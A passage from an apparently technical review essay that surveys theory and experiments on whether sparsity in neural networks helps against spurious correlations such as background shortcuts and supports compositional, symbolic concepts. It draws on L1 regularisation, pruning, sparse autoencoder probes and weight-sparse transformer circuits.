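Ng contrasts this with *rotation-invariant* learners, whose predictions stay the same if all the training and test inputs are rotated in the same way. Such a learner does not favour the original features over mixtures of them. For every such learner, there is a problem in which the label depends only on whether one feature passes a threshold, but learning it takes a number of examples at least proportional to the total number of features. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty is rotation-invariant,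 and so are neural networks trained by ordinary backpropagation if their random starting weights favour no direction.

In Ng's experiments with 100 examples and one relevant feature, the error with L1 regularization stayed low even with 1,000 features, while the error with L2 regularization quickly approached 50%, the error rate of random guessing. L1 also did better when three features were relevant, and when all of them were relevant but most only slightly.

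These results depend on the relevant features being among the inputs. A weight of 1 on one feature has an L1 penalty of 1, but if the inputs are rotated by 45 degrees, the same rule needs two weights of about 0.71, and the penalty rises to about 1.41. L1 is therefore useful for choosing among ready-made features, but much less useful when "cow" is a complicated function of thousands of pixels. The lower bound is a worst case, and it does not cover transformers trained with Adam, a common training method that is not rotation-invariant because it rescales the update to each weight separately.

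The most important assumption for the argument about brains and transformers is that new examples come from the same source as the training data. The theorem guarantees that the learner will do nearly as well as a good sparse rule on that source. If that rule is "grass means cow", the learner can meet the guarantee by learning this shortcut.

Cheng and colleagues found that the interactions in trained networks that fail to carry over to test data mostly involve a medium number of input parts. Chance correlations may also explain this result, because there are more medium-sized sets of parts that could produce them. An input with ten parts has 252 sets of five parts, but only ten single parts and one set of all ten.

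### Two cases with systematic correlations

For systematic correlations, the effect of sparsity depends on whether the true evidence or the false evidence is more concentrated. Two small examples show this. In both, the two labels are equally common and the features are independent given the label, so among examples with the same label, whether one feature is right does not affect the chance that another is. The most accurate rule then lets each feature vote, and a feature that is right with probability p gets a vote of weight

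ln(p / (1 − p))

This gives 2.94 for a feature that is right 95% of the time, 2.20 for 90% and 0.85 for 70%.

In the first example, one false cue is right 95% of the time in training, and three true features are each right 90% of the time. Outside the training data, the cue is right only 5% of the time, while the true features are still each right 90% of the time. For each number of features allowed, the table shows the rule that is most accurate in training. For comparison, it also shows a rule that uses only the true features.

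| Features used | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with the cue reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The cue | 95% | 5% |
| The cue and one true feature | 95% | 5% |
| The cue and two true features | 98% | 82% |
| The cue and three true features | 99% | 74% |
| Three true features only | 97% | 97% |

A learner limited to one feature uses the cue and fails almost completely when it reverses. Adding one true feature makes no difference, because the cue always overrides it. With the cue and all three true features, the true features determine the answer whenever all three are right, which happens 73% of the time, and the cue decides nearly all the other cases. The three-feature rule does slightly better after the reversal than the four-feature rule, so using more features does not always help. The safest rule is also sparse, since it leaves out the cue, but a learner has no reason to choose it because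 it does worse on the training data than the rules that combine the cue with two or three true features.

The second example has one true feature that is right 95% of the time and twenty false cues that are each right 70% of the time. A learner limited to one feature takes the true one and scores 95% before and after the cues reverse. The full weighting scores 99% in training but only 11% after the reversal, because it takes only four more cues on one side than the other to outweigh the true feature. If the cues instead become useless, each right half the time, the full weighting still falls to 72%.

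A feature's average vote shows how much evidence it contributes:

(2p − 1) ln(p / (1 − p))

In the first example, the true features contribute 5.3 in total and the cue 2.7. In the second, the true feature contributes 2.7 and the cues 6.8. Reversing a cue changes the sign of its average vote, so a rule that uses every feature usually still works after the reversal only if the true features contribute more in total than the cues. A rule that uses only the most accurate feature still works if that feature is a true one.

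Photographs of cows probably resemble the first example, because the evidence for a cow is spread over its head, legs and body, while the grass is one large cue. A diagnosis might resemble the second, with one decisive laboratory test and many weak hints from the patient's hospital, ward and paperwork. Nobody knows which pattern is more common, so we can't predict whether a general preference for few features will make a model rely on shortcuts more or less.

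The usual way of choosing how sparse to be does not help. Ng sets the strength of the L1 penalty by testing rules on held-out data. With plenty of data, this method would pick the full weighting in both examples, because that weighting scores 99%. A learner would use only one feature if something else limited it, such as a shortage of data or energy.

### Simplicity bias

Neural networks often behave like the learner that takes one cue, even though they aren't limited to one feature. They tend to learn simple rules before complex ones, which researchers call *simplicity bias*. Many think this bias helps large networks generalise well, because simple rules are less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

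*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested how far this tendency goes. They defined a feature's simplicity as the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the examples from that feature alone. One threshold on a simple feature separates the two classes, while along a more complex feature the classes alternate in five or seven bands. In one data set, each example had one simple feature and 49 features with five bands, and any one of the 50 was enough to predict the label perfectly.

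The trained networks used only the simple feature. Shuffling its values between examples reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features did not change their predictions. The result was the same with 249 complex features. The networks were able to learn the complex features, since those trained without the simple one did so and reached 100% accuracy.

Shah and colleagues found the same behaviour with images. They placed a handwritten 0 above each photograph of a car and a 1 above each photograph of a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digits, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart 95.4% of the time from the photographs alone.

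Networks can rely on a simple feature even when a complex one would make them more accurate. In another test, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex, seven-band feature could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the simple one and scored about 95% on new examples from the same source. Neither training several networks and combining their answers nor training on deliberately altered inputs solved the problem.

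These networks are sparse in the features they rely on, but not necessarily in their activity or weights. A preference for few features would not explain the results by itself, since a network could rely on a single feature whether that feature had seven bands or one threshold. The results arise because the networks prefer features that are easy to learn and then ignore the rest. Shah and colleagues suggest that spurious features are often simple, which would explain why networks rely on them so much. This is plausible for backgrounds and colours, but in their data sets the simple feature is far easier to learn than the others, and real features may differ less in difficulty.

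Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, show how one feature can take over. They analyse a small convolutional network that learns from a true feature of strength c, which is always right, and a false cue of strength s, which is right in a share α of the training examples. How well the network has learned a feature, x, grows at each step according to

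x_next = x + ηAx²

where η is the learning rate and A depends on the feature's strength and reliability. Because growth depends on the square of x, a small lead soon becomes a large one. The network learns the cue first if

c³ < s³(2α − 1)

When the cue is right in 95% of the examples, the network learns it first if the true feature is less than about 97% as strong as the cue. When the cue is right in 60%, the true feature must be less than about 58% as strong for this to happen. At this stage of training, when the network has learned only the cue, it is as accurate as the cue on new examples from the same source. Its worst-group accuracy is zero, because it is wrong on every example where the cue is wrong. If the true feature is stronger than the cue, the network learns the true feature first, however unbalanced the examples are.

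*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for another type of small network. Early in training, the influence of a spurious cue grows with its strength and with how much more often it appears with one label than with the other. If the cue also varies less relative to its strength than the true feature does, the network soon relies almost exclusively on the cue for most examples.

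In Deng and colleagues' model, the cue no longer helps when the data are balanced (α = 50%). However, *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that simplicity bias can cause harm even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, when one group of examples is harder for a network to learn than another.

### When few neurons fit badly

Sparsity can also make a learner generalise worse when there is no spurious correlation. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of training the same kind of network. In *feature learning*, the starting weights are small, and the hidden neurons turn towards useful directions in the data until they point in relatively few distinct directions. In *lazy training*, the starting weights are large, so the neurons hardly change, and the network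 combines neurons that point in a broad spread of nearly random directions. "Sparse" here means that the network has few distinct neurons, regardless of how many are active at a time.

A function built from a small number of ReLU neurons has sharp bends, so it fits poorly when the target should change gradually. Petrini and colleagues calculate that when the inputs lie on the surface of an ordinary sphere and the target is smooth enough, ten times as much training data cuts the squared error about 1,000-fold with lazy training but about 316-fold with feature learning. For rough targets, the error falls at the same rate with both.

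They then trained fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives every pixel, on three standard sets of images. Lazily trained networks generalised better than those with few distinct neurons, and their predictions changed less when the researchers warped the images by about one pixel on average. A good classifier should hardly react to such warping, because a slightly warped picture of a car is still a picture of a car.

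Sparse features do help when the answer depends on only a few directions in the input, such as when the corner pixels are irrelevant. Convolutional networks also benefit from learning features, and become more stable to warping as they learn them. The result therefore shows that sparse features suit some tasks and not others, rather than that they hurt transformers. *The Impact of Activation Sparsity on Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) also gives a reason to be cautious about activity sparsity, which rose in convolutional networks shortly before their test error did.

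### Sparse causes

A stronger proposal is to look for sparsity in how things affect one another. A learner would prefer explanations in which each thing has few direct causes and each change in the world has few sources, but it could use any number of features to recognise those things and changes.

*The Consciousness Prior* (Bengio, 2017) offers an early version of this idea, based on human attention. A brain holds a great deal of information at any moment, but a conscious thought combines only a few concepts. Bengio proposes a network with a large internal state and an attention mechanism that picks a few elements from it. Training would reward the network when those elements can be combined into a useful statement about the world, such as a correct prediction, which would push it to form elements suited to such statements. For example, when a pile of blocks is about to fall, it is hard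 to predict every pixel but fairly easy to predict whether the blocks will land on the table.

This kind of sparsity means that each thought contains few concepts. It does not require few active neurons, though Bengio says the large state would probably be sparse if one wanted to imitate biology. The paper contains no experiments and does not settle how the network should learn what to attend to. Rewarding the network only for accurate predictions would not work, because it could succeed by attending to things that are trivial to predict.

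*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) develops the proposal with the example "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground", which makes a strong prediction from very few variables. No similar statement works for pixels, since three pixels rarely determine a fourth. A preference for short, predictive statements therefore favors replacing pixels with concepts such as "ball" and "ground". This supports premise 2, the claim that sparse systems tend to form symbolic concepts, if "sparse" refers to the relations between concepts. But a spurious correlation can also be short and predictive, as "cows stand on grass" is on farms.

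To exclude shortcuts of this kind, a learner has to see what happens when conditions change. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) states the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis, which says that small changes in the data usually come from changes in only a few of the mechanisms that produce it. A causal model gives each mechanism its own factor:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | direct causes of xᵢ)

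Suppose rain makes the pavement wet. The pavement is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry days, and it rains on half of all days. Then a rainier season begins.

| Probability | Before | Rainier season |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 50% | 80% |
| Wet pavement on a rainy day | 90% | 90% |
| Wet pavement | 50% | 74% |
| Rain on a day with wet pavement | 90% | 97% |

A model that treats rain as the cause of wet pavement uses the first two rows and has to change only one of them between seasons, while a model that treats wet pavement as the cause of rain uses the last two and has to change both. The number of changes therefore reveals the direction of causation, which could not be determined from one season's data. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, turn this idea into a score for candidate causal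 structures. If the hypothesis holds, the score identifies the whole structure with high probability.

Similarly, moving from farms to beaches changes the mechanism that determines where cows stand, but not the one that gives a cow its shape. A learner with photographs from both places can discover that the correlation between cows and grass no longer holds on beaches, but cows' shape stays the same. As *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) explains, a causal model then needs changes only to the affected part, whereas other models may need full retraining.

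### Learning the variables from images

These methods assume that the learner already has variables such as "rain" or "cow". Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, ask when a learner could discover such variables from raw data. In their main example, a learner sees images of a tree, a robot and a ball, and knows what commands a remote control sends to the robot. It does not know that the images depend on the positions of these three objects. The tree stays still, the robot responds to the commands and can bump into the tree, and the ball can bounce off both.

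A learner could describe the same images with mixed variables, such as the sum and difference of the tree's and the robot's positions, but a command would then affect two variables instead of one. The true description has seven direct influences from one moment to the next, including the command's, and the mixed one has nine. A penalty on the number of influences therefore favours the description that treats the objects separately.

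Lachapelle and colleagues prove that a learner that fits the data exactly with the fewest influences recovers the true variables, apart from their order and scale, under several conditions:

- Each image, without noise, determines the values of all the variables.
- The variables affect one another only over time, never within the same moment.
- The commands and the earlier positions vary enough, and have varied enough effects, to reveal every influence.
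- The pattern of influences singles out each variable.

An action can affect more than one variable and still meet the last condition. Suppose one action affects variables 1 and 2, another affects 1 and 3, and a third affects 2 and 3. The first two actions share only variable 1, and the other pairs of actions single out variables 2 and 3 in the same way. The learner doesn't need to know in advance which variables an action affects.

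A test of the theory used artificial data, in which a random network turned ten hidden variables into 20 observed numbers. With a suitable penalty on influences, the method recovered the hidden variables much better than earlier methods, but without the penalty it did only about as well. A penalty that was too strong removed real influences.

An extended version, *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024), drops the assumption that the probabilities follow a particular family of formulas. It also describes cases where the pattern of influences does not single out every variable, so the learner can separate some variables while others stay mixed.

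These theorems give the best theoretical support for a link between sparsity and reusable concepts, but the sparsity they require is in the world's causal influences and in the learner's model of them, so every unit in the network could be active all the time. They also require data in which different things change at different times. If cows and grass always appeared, moved and disappeared together, a learner could not separate them by preferring fewer influences. Even a learner with separate variables for cows and grass could use the grass to identify cows.

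## Experiments on sparsity and spurious correlations

In theory, a preference for few features can either protect a learner from shortcuts or push it towards them, so experiments have to settle which it does. Most of the experiments date from before 2025 and use image classifiers that are small by today's standards. In nearly all of them, the sparse method gets help in finding the spurious cue, such as group labels, a clustering of the examples or a person's judgement. These results are evidence for sparsity only if a dense network given the same help does worse.

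### The standard tests

To make the Waterbirds data set, researchers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. A network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, from landbirds, such as woodpeckers. The background suits the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images. The other 240 are mismatched, and only 56 of those show the rarer kind of mismatch. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the usual task is to say whether a person's hair is blond. Gender is the spurious cue, since 14% of the photographs show blond women and only 1% blond men. In sets of coloured digits, each digit nearly always has its own colour during training, but not in the test.

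A rule that looks only at the background gets 95% of the Waterbirds training images right, so a network can have high average accuracy while relying on the background. Researchers sort the test images into groups by answer and cue (waterbirds on land, for example) and report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the network does worst. The background rule scores zero by this measure. A classifier that calls nobody in CelebA blond also scores zero, although it is right for 85% of the photographs. Several teams report that after ordinary training, ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, reaches about 75% on the worst group of Waterbirds and just under 50% on that of CelebA.

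### Smaller networks

The idea that removing weights might help comes from experiments on model size. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of many sizes with *reweighting*, which makes errors on rare groups count for more. CelebA has about 44 times as many women who aren't blond as blond men, so an error on a blond man counted about 44 times as much as an error on one of those women.

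With reweighting, larger networks did better on average but worse on the worst group. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit every training example had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had an error of 26.6%, compared with 42.4% for the best large one.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by memorisation. A small network cannot memorise the exceptions, so the heavy penalty on rare groups forces it to learn a rule that works for every group. A large network can reach zero training error with either that rule or the spurious one, and it tends to learn whichever leaves fewer examples to memorise. In Waterbirds, it would have to memorise 240 exceptions if it used the background, but about 480 if it used a rule based on the bird itself that was right for 90% of the images.

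In the simulations, making the network larger did no harm when the groups were equally large or when the spurious cue was less informative than the true features. Discarding data from the common groups also worked, and a large network trained on a balanced subset with less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small network trained on all of it. A large network can therefore avoid the shortcut if someone can balance the data.

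Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) later varied the depth and width of several types of network without the reweighting, in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. Larger networks never did worse on the worst group. Among networks pre-trained on other data, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. MultiNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, and words like "never" are the spurious cue. On Waterbirds, a pre-trained network with 152 layers had about 18% less worst-group error than one with 18 layers. The case for small networks thus applies mainly to training that already uses group labels. It is also only indirect evidence about sparsity, since the small networks were dense.

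### Sparse training from the start

*REST* (Zhao, Yin and colleagues, 2023) tested connection sparsity directly. The method starts with a small random set of connections, then repeatedly removes the weakest ones and adds new ones elsewhere. It also multiplies the loss by a factor of 10 to 80 on examples that break the spurious correlation.

The experiments used coloured digits, photographs of ten kinds of object in which each kind usually has its own texture, and faces whose age the network has to judge, with gender as the spurious cue. The table gives accuracy when only 0.5% of the training examples break the correlation. For faces, the test set contains only images that break it.

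| Training | Digits | Textured photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ordinary | 20.0% | 16.8% | 39.8% |
| Dense, probably reweighted | 45.7% | 25.9% | 41.8% |
| Sparse, probably not reweighted | 36.3% | 23.5% | 50% |
| Sparse and reweighted | 48.3% | 26.7% | 63.5% |

The first row shows ordinary training, with figures calculated from the improvements over it that Zhao and colleagues state in their introduction. They also label the second row as ordinary training in their main results, but its figures are too high to match those improvements, so it is probably the reweighted dense network they describe as a baseline. The third row is RigL, an existing sparse training method, which they seem to have run without reweighting.

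On this reading, reweighting accounts for most of the gain on digits and textured photographs, where adding sparsity contributes only 2.6 and 0.8 percentage points, compared with 21.7 points on faces. In the third row, sparse training without reweighting beats ordinary dense training on all three datasets. This is the closest thing to evidence that sparsity helps by itself.

But the evidence is weak. A network that guessed between "young" and "old" would also score 50% on faces. The comparison also favored the sparse networks, since the researchers report whichever density gave the best result. For faces, that was 0.05%, or about 5,600 of the dense network's 11 million weights. They did not include a small dense network with the same number of weights, so the gain could come from having fewer weights, as in the experiments on model size, rather than from sparse connections.

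### Pruning a trained network

Engineers more often make a network sparse by pruning it after training. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), Sara Hooker and colleagues found that pruning can leave average accuracy almost unchanged while concentrating the new errors in groups that are rare in the data. Worst-group accuracy measures performance on such groups, so pruning alone may worsen the errors that a shortcut causes.

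Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, asked whether a better choice of connections could reverse this. Their method, PRUSC, needs no labels for the spurious cue and works in four steps:

1. Train a dense network in the ordinary way and sort the training images into eight clusters by their activations in the last hidden layer.
2. Select about a tenth of the images, including those that landed in a cluster dominated by the other answer. These are often the images that break the spurious correlation.
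3. Prune about half of the weights, using a *contrastive loss*. This favours connections that give similar activations to images with the same answer from different clusters, and different activations to images from the same cluster.
4. Train the remaining weights briefly on the selected images.

PRUSC uses the clusters in place of group labels. In CelebA, about 97% of the images in a cluster typically showed people of the same gender, although the network was trained only to recognise blond hair. PRUSC raised worst-group accuracy from 49.7% to 89.7% on CelebA and from 74.9% to 82.5% on Waterbirds. On photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches on the skin appear only in benign cases, it raised worst-group accuracy from 34.4% to 75.1%.

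Le and colleagues then tested a smaller network on CelebA with the steps switched on and off, which shows how much the pruning contributed.

| Treatment | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48.5% |
| Ordinary pruning, then training on the selected images | 41.8% |
| Training on the selected images without pruning | 78.9% |
| Pruning with the contrastive loss only | 43.7% |
| Pruning with the contrastive loss, then training on the selected images | 89.6% |

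Training on the selected images produces about 30 of the 41 points gained, without any sparsity. Ordinary pruning cancels the benefit of those images, even though average accuracy stays at 91.5%. Pruning with the contrastive loss adds the last 11 points. It is uncertain whether sparsity contributes to those 11 points, because no version first adjusted a dense network with the contrastive loss and then trained it on the selected images without that loss.

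Another pruning method in the comparison identifies exceptions by finding images that the network got wrong early in training. It scored 73.2% on CelebA but 66.4% on Waterbirds, below the unpruned network. So how a method identifies the exceptions seems to matter more than whether it prunes.

The paper gives one example of sparsity imposed without using information about the cue. In a task with two input numbers, one of which nearly separates the classes by itself, a dense network relied almost entirely on that number. A network trained with a random half of its weights removed learned a more curved boundary that depended less on that number. The paper reports no worst-group figures for this example, and the researchers recommend training a dense network first.

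### Removing sparse features

Pruning removes weights, which seldom have a clear meaning. Sparse autoencoders produce a list of features that a person can interpret, each active in particular kinds of text. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses these features in a method called SHIFT, where a person decides which ones a classifier should stop using.

The researchers built a classifier on Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a nurse. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the answer perfectly, and there was no way to tell from the labels whether the classifier should learn gender or profession. The researchers found 67 features that influenced the classifier's answers. They read examples of text that activated each one, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to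 zero.

| Change to the classifier | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Remove 55 features chosen by a person | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrain on the original data | 89.0% |
| Remove 55 features chosen with gender labels | 62.9% |
| Remove 55 units chosen with gender labels | 41.5% |
| Train on balanced data instead | 91.9% |

The large gain depends on the person knowing that a nurse's gender has nothing to do with nursing, but the sparse features let the person use that knowledge. The researchers tried to do the same with individual units but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. When they used labels instead to choose what to remove, removing features also worked better than removing units, by 21 points. That comparison is slightly biased towards features, because one feature can spread across many units, so removing it changes more of the model's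 activations.

Pythia's activations stayed dense, and the autoencoders represented them as sparse features. The result is evidence that sparse features can help correct a model, but not that a sparse model would have avoided learning the shortcut.

*SAEBench* (2025) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of sparse autoencoders. A second classifier, trained to recognise the spurious cue, picks the features to remove in place of a person, so the test needs labels for the cue. If the autoencoder has separate features for gender and profession, removing the gender features should leave the profession features intact.

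*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) suggests that the test is unreliable. It applied the test to autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B at many points during their training. When the test removed 500 features, scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. When it removed ten, scores still fell for two of the four autoencoders. On artificial data, where the true features are known, worse autoencoders tended to score higher when the test removed many features. These findings don't undermine the original SHIFT result, but better scores on the automatic version are poor evidence that an autoencoder separates true features from spurious ones.

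### Classifiers built on sparse features

If sparse features suit the way the world divides into concepts, a classifier built on a few of them should generalise well without a person editing it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this with *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a language model's activations. The probes were trained on activations from Gemma 2 9B for 113 tasks, such as recognising whether a headline appeared on a front page. Sparse probes used the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two answers, while ordinary probes used the dense activations.

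Sparse probes beat ordinary probes on only 2.2% of the tasks. On average, they did not help when examples were few, when one answer was rare or when some of the training labels were wrong. In eight tests where the wording or language changed after training, they often generalised worse than ordinary probes. These tests did not measure worst-group accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about spurious correlations.

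The researchers also tested whether spurious features caused the failures. They asked a language model to rank eight features by relevance and kept only the best. This improved scores on two tasks slightly, by 0.024 and 0.052 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the loss from the change in wording was much larger. One feature scored 0.99 at identifying the phrase "living room" in English, but only 0.64 when the sentences were in French. The feature was relevant but too narrow, because it represented an English phrase instead of the concept.

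Reading the features exposed a shortcut in a data set of human and AI writing. One feature separated the two with a score of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. But the researchers also found this shortcut by looking at which words most activated an ordinary probe.

Sparsity had a clearer advantage on a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. A panel of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a probe with a single feature matched the panel more often than one with 128 features, which matched it considerably more often than the ordinary probe. A rule with one feature can't easily fit wrong labels, but this helps only against accidents in the data, not against shortcuts.

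Other studies of sparse probes have been more favourable, partly because they combined each feature's activity across a whole text rather than using only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, the sparse probes' share of wins rose to 19.6%. It fell back to 8.7% when the dense probes could use the whole text too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that the favourable and unfavourable results need not conflict, since the studies differ in their features, classifiers and baselines. It calls for a comparison that holds the model, data and tuning effort fixed.

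*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, a 2025 case study by Lovis Heindrich and colleagues, tested whether sparse autoencoder features could identify questions that a model can answer. Ordinary probes did better than these features on the kind of question used in training, and both methods transferred unevenly to other kinds. Using a sparse description did not reliably pick out the features that generalise.

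### What dense networks already know

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that a dense network which relies on a shortcut has often learned the true features too. The argument for sparsity often assumes that it hasn't. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, the worst-group accuracy of networks trained on Waterbirds rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even a network trained without any mismatched birds and backgrounds improved from 38.4% to 94%.

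The networks could recognise birds, but their last layer gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore kept the other layers fixed and trained a new last layer on a small set of images with all groups equally represented. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about four points on each dataset, as expected when a network stops using a cue that is usually right.

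They also revisited Shah and colleagues' images, each of which shows a digit above a photograph of a vehicle. Networks trained on these images had relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle. When the digit always predicted the answer, information about the vehicle was hard to recover from the network. When the digit was wrong in as few as 1% of the training images, a new last layer could recover that information almost completely. A few exceptions were therefore enough for the network to learn the vehicle feature, but it still did not rely on it.

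Sparsity plays a small part in this method through the L1 penalty on the new last layer, but the balanced images determine which features the penalty removes. With the original, unbalanced images, the same penalty could just as well keep the background features and remove the bird features.

Retraining the last layer isn't a complete cure. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested it on medical data and found that it can improve the worst group but leaves networks susceptible to spurious correlations. It also requires group labels. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, removed most of that requirement by giving each image in a held-out set a weight proportional to

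e^(−γp)

where p is the probability that the trained network gives to the correct answer, and γ controls how strongly the weights favour its mistakes. With γ at 4.4, an image with a p of 10% counts about 34 times as much as one with a p of 90%. On Waterbirds, this setting, together with a correction for how common each answer is, brought the four groups' shares of the total weight to between 15% and 31%, although the groups make up between 1% and 73% of the images. The method still uses group labels to choose settings such as γ.

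Changing a single weight can make a network rely less on a spurious cue. In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) copied a trained network and taught the copy's last layer to recognise the cue, such as a water background. They found the connection that mattered most for recognising it and changed the corresponding weight in the original network. Worst-group accuracy rose from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds and from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA. The user has to know what the cue is and monitor group accuracies to decide how much to change the weight. The edit doesn't make the network sparser, because it gives the weight a new value instead of setting it to zero.

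### Sparsity without information about the cue

None of these experiments establishes that sparsity alone protects a network from systematic spurious correlations. The best candidate is sparse training without reweighting in the study by Zhao and colleagues, but that result depends on an uncertain reading of their baselines, and the study has no dense network of equal size for comparison. The results on ordinary pruning are evidence against such protection. The large gains come from methods that also use information about the spurious cue from labels, clusters or a person, and dense networks given the same kind of information often do about as well.

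The experiments also vary only the number of weights, connections or features in a classifier, and not the share of units active at a time, which is the kind of sparsity that matters most in comparisons with brains. None tests a mixture of experts either. A router might send cows and grass to different experts, or send every picture with grass to the same one, so we can't predict the result from the design alone. A fair test would train networks with the same number of weights on the same biased data, vary only how many units are active, and choose all settings without group labels.

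## Experiments on sparsity and composition

A network could avoid every shortcut in its training data and still lack symbolic concepts, because such concepts must also work in combinations the network has never seen. Researchers call this ability *compositional generalisation*. A network that has seen red squares, red circles and blue circles should recognise a blue square. Few studies of sparsity test this directly. Most look for parts of a network that seem reusable. Finding them is weaker evidence, because a network can contain such parts and still combine them wrongly.

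### Compositional sparsity

One theory links composition to a kind of sparsity in the task itself. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that deep networks succeed because the functions they learn are *compositionally sparse*, an idea that builds on earlier work by Tomaso Poggio and others. A compositionally sparse function can be built from simpler functions that each depend on only a few variables, and the number of simpler functions must grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of inputs.

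Suppose a learner has to give the last digit of the sum of eight digits. A table of every possible case would have 100 million rows. But the learner can instead add the first two digits, keep the last digit of the result, add the third digit, and so on. Each of the seven additions needs a table of only 100 rows, or 700 rows in all.

The seven additions are also identical, so a single table of 100 rows would be enough. This further saving comes from reuse. Compositional sparsity does not require reuse, because its definition limits only the number of parts and the number of inputs to each. A symbolic concept has to be reusable, so compositional sparsity alone does not guarantee one.

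Neural networks have the same scaling problem as the tables. To approximate a function of d inputs to within an error ε, a network with one hidden layer may need on the order of ε^(−d) parameters. If the function is composed of parts with two inputs each, a deep network whose connections match that structure needs only about dε^(−2). For eight inputs and an error of 0.1, these formulas give 100 million parameters for the network with one hidden layer and 800 for the deep network, ignoring constant factors.

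In this theory, sparsity is a property of the function and doesn't limit how many units are active. All eight digits affect the answer, and a network that computes it may use every unit for every input. The property also doesn't single out a special class of tasks. Danhofer and colleagues prove that any function a computer can calculate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse, because a circuit of logic gates with a few inputs each can compute it. Such functions include the odd-or-even rule, whose Harsanyi interactions are all nonzero. They also include shortcuts such as "if there is grass, answer cow", which is very sparse because it depends on only one feature.

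A function that can be represented compactly may still be hard to learn. In 1986 Oded Goldreich and colleagues proved that no efficient method can learn every small logic circuit from examples of its inputs and outputs, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as cryptography requires. Learning becomes much easier when the examples include intermediate results. For example, a learner that sees the running totals of a sum can learn each addition separately. Danhofer and colleagues suggest that language models get this kind of help from step-by-step reasoning in text. In general, though, a network may never learn the parts that make up its task, even if it is large enough to represent them.

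### Transformers with few weights

A network whose units have few connections might be more likely to find the parts of a task when each part has few inputs. In November 2025, OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, in which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers of this kind on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, keeping fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The models also had mild activity sparsity, with one in four activations nonzero at the points where layers read, process and write information.

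The researchers then looked for the *circuit* behind each of 20 simple skills, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. A circuit is the smallest set of connected units that can still perform the skill. They found each circuit by freezing as many units as possible at their average activation while keeping the model's error on the task below a set level. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Freezing only the units in a circuit badly damaged the skill, so the model had no second way of performing it.

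The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit in the first feed-forward layer is active for any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The model therefore represents the presence of a quotation mark separately from its type, and uses the same mechanism for both types. This supports premise 2, that sparse systems tend to form symbolic concepts, at least for a very simple pair of concepts.

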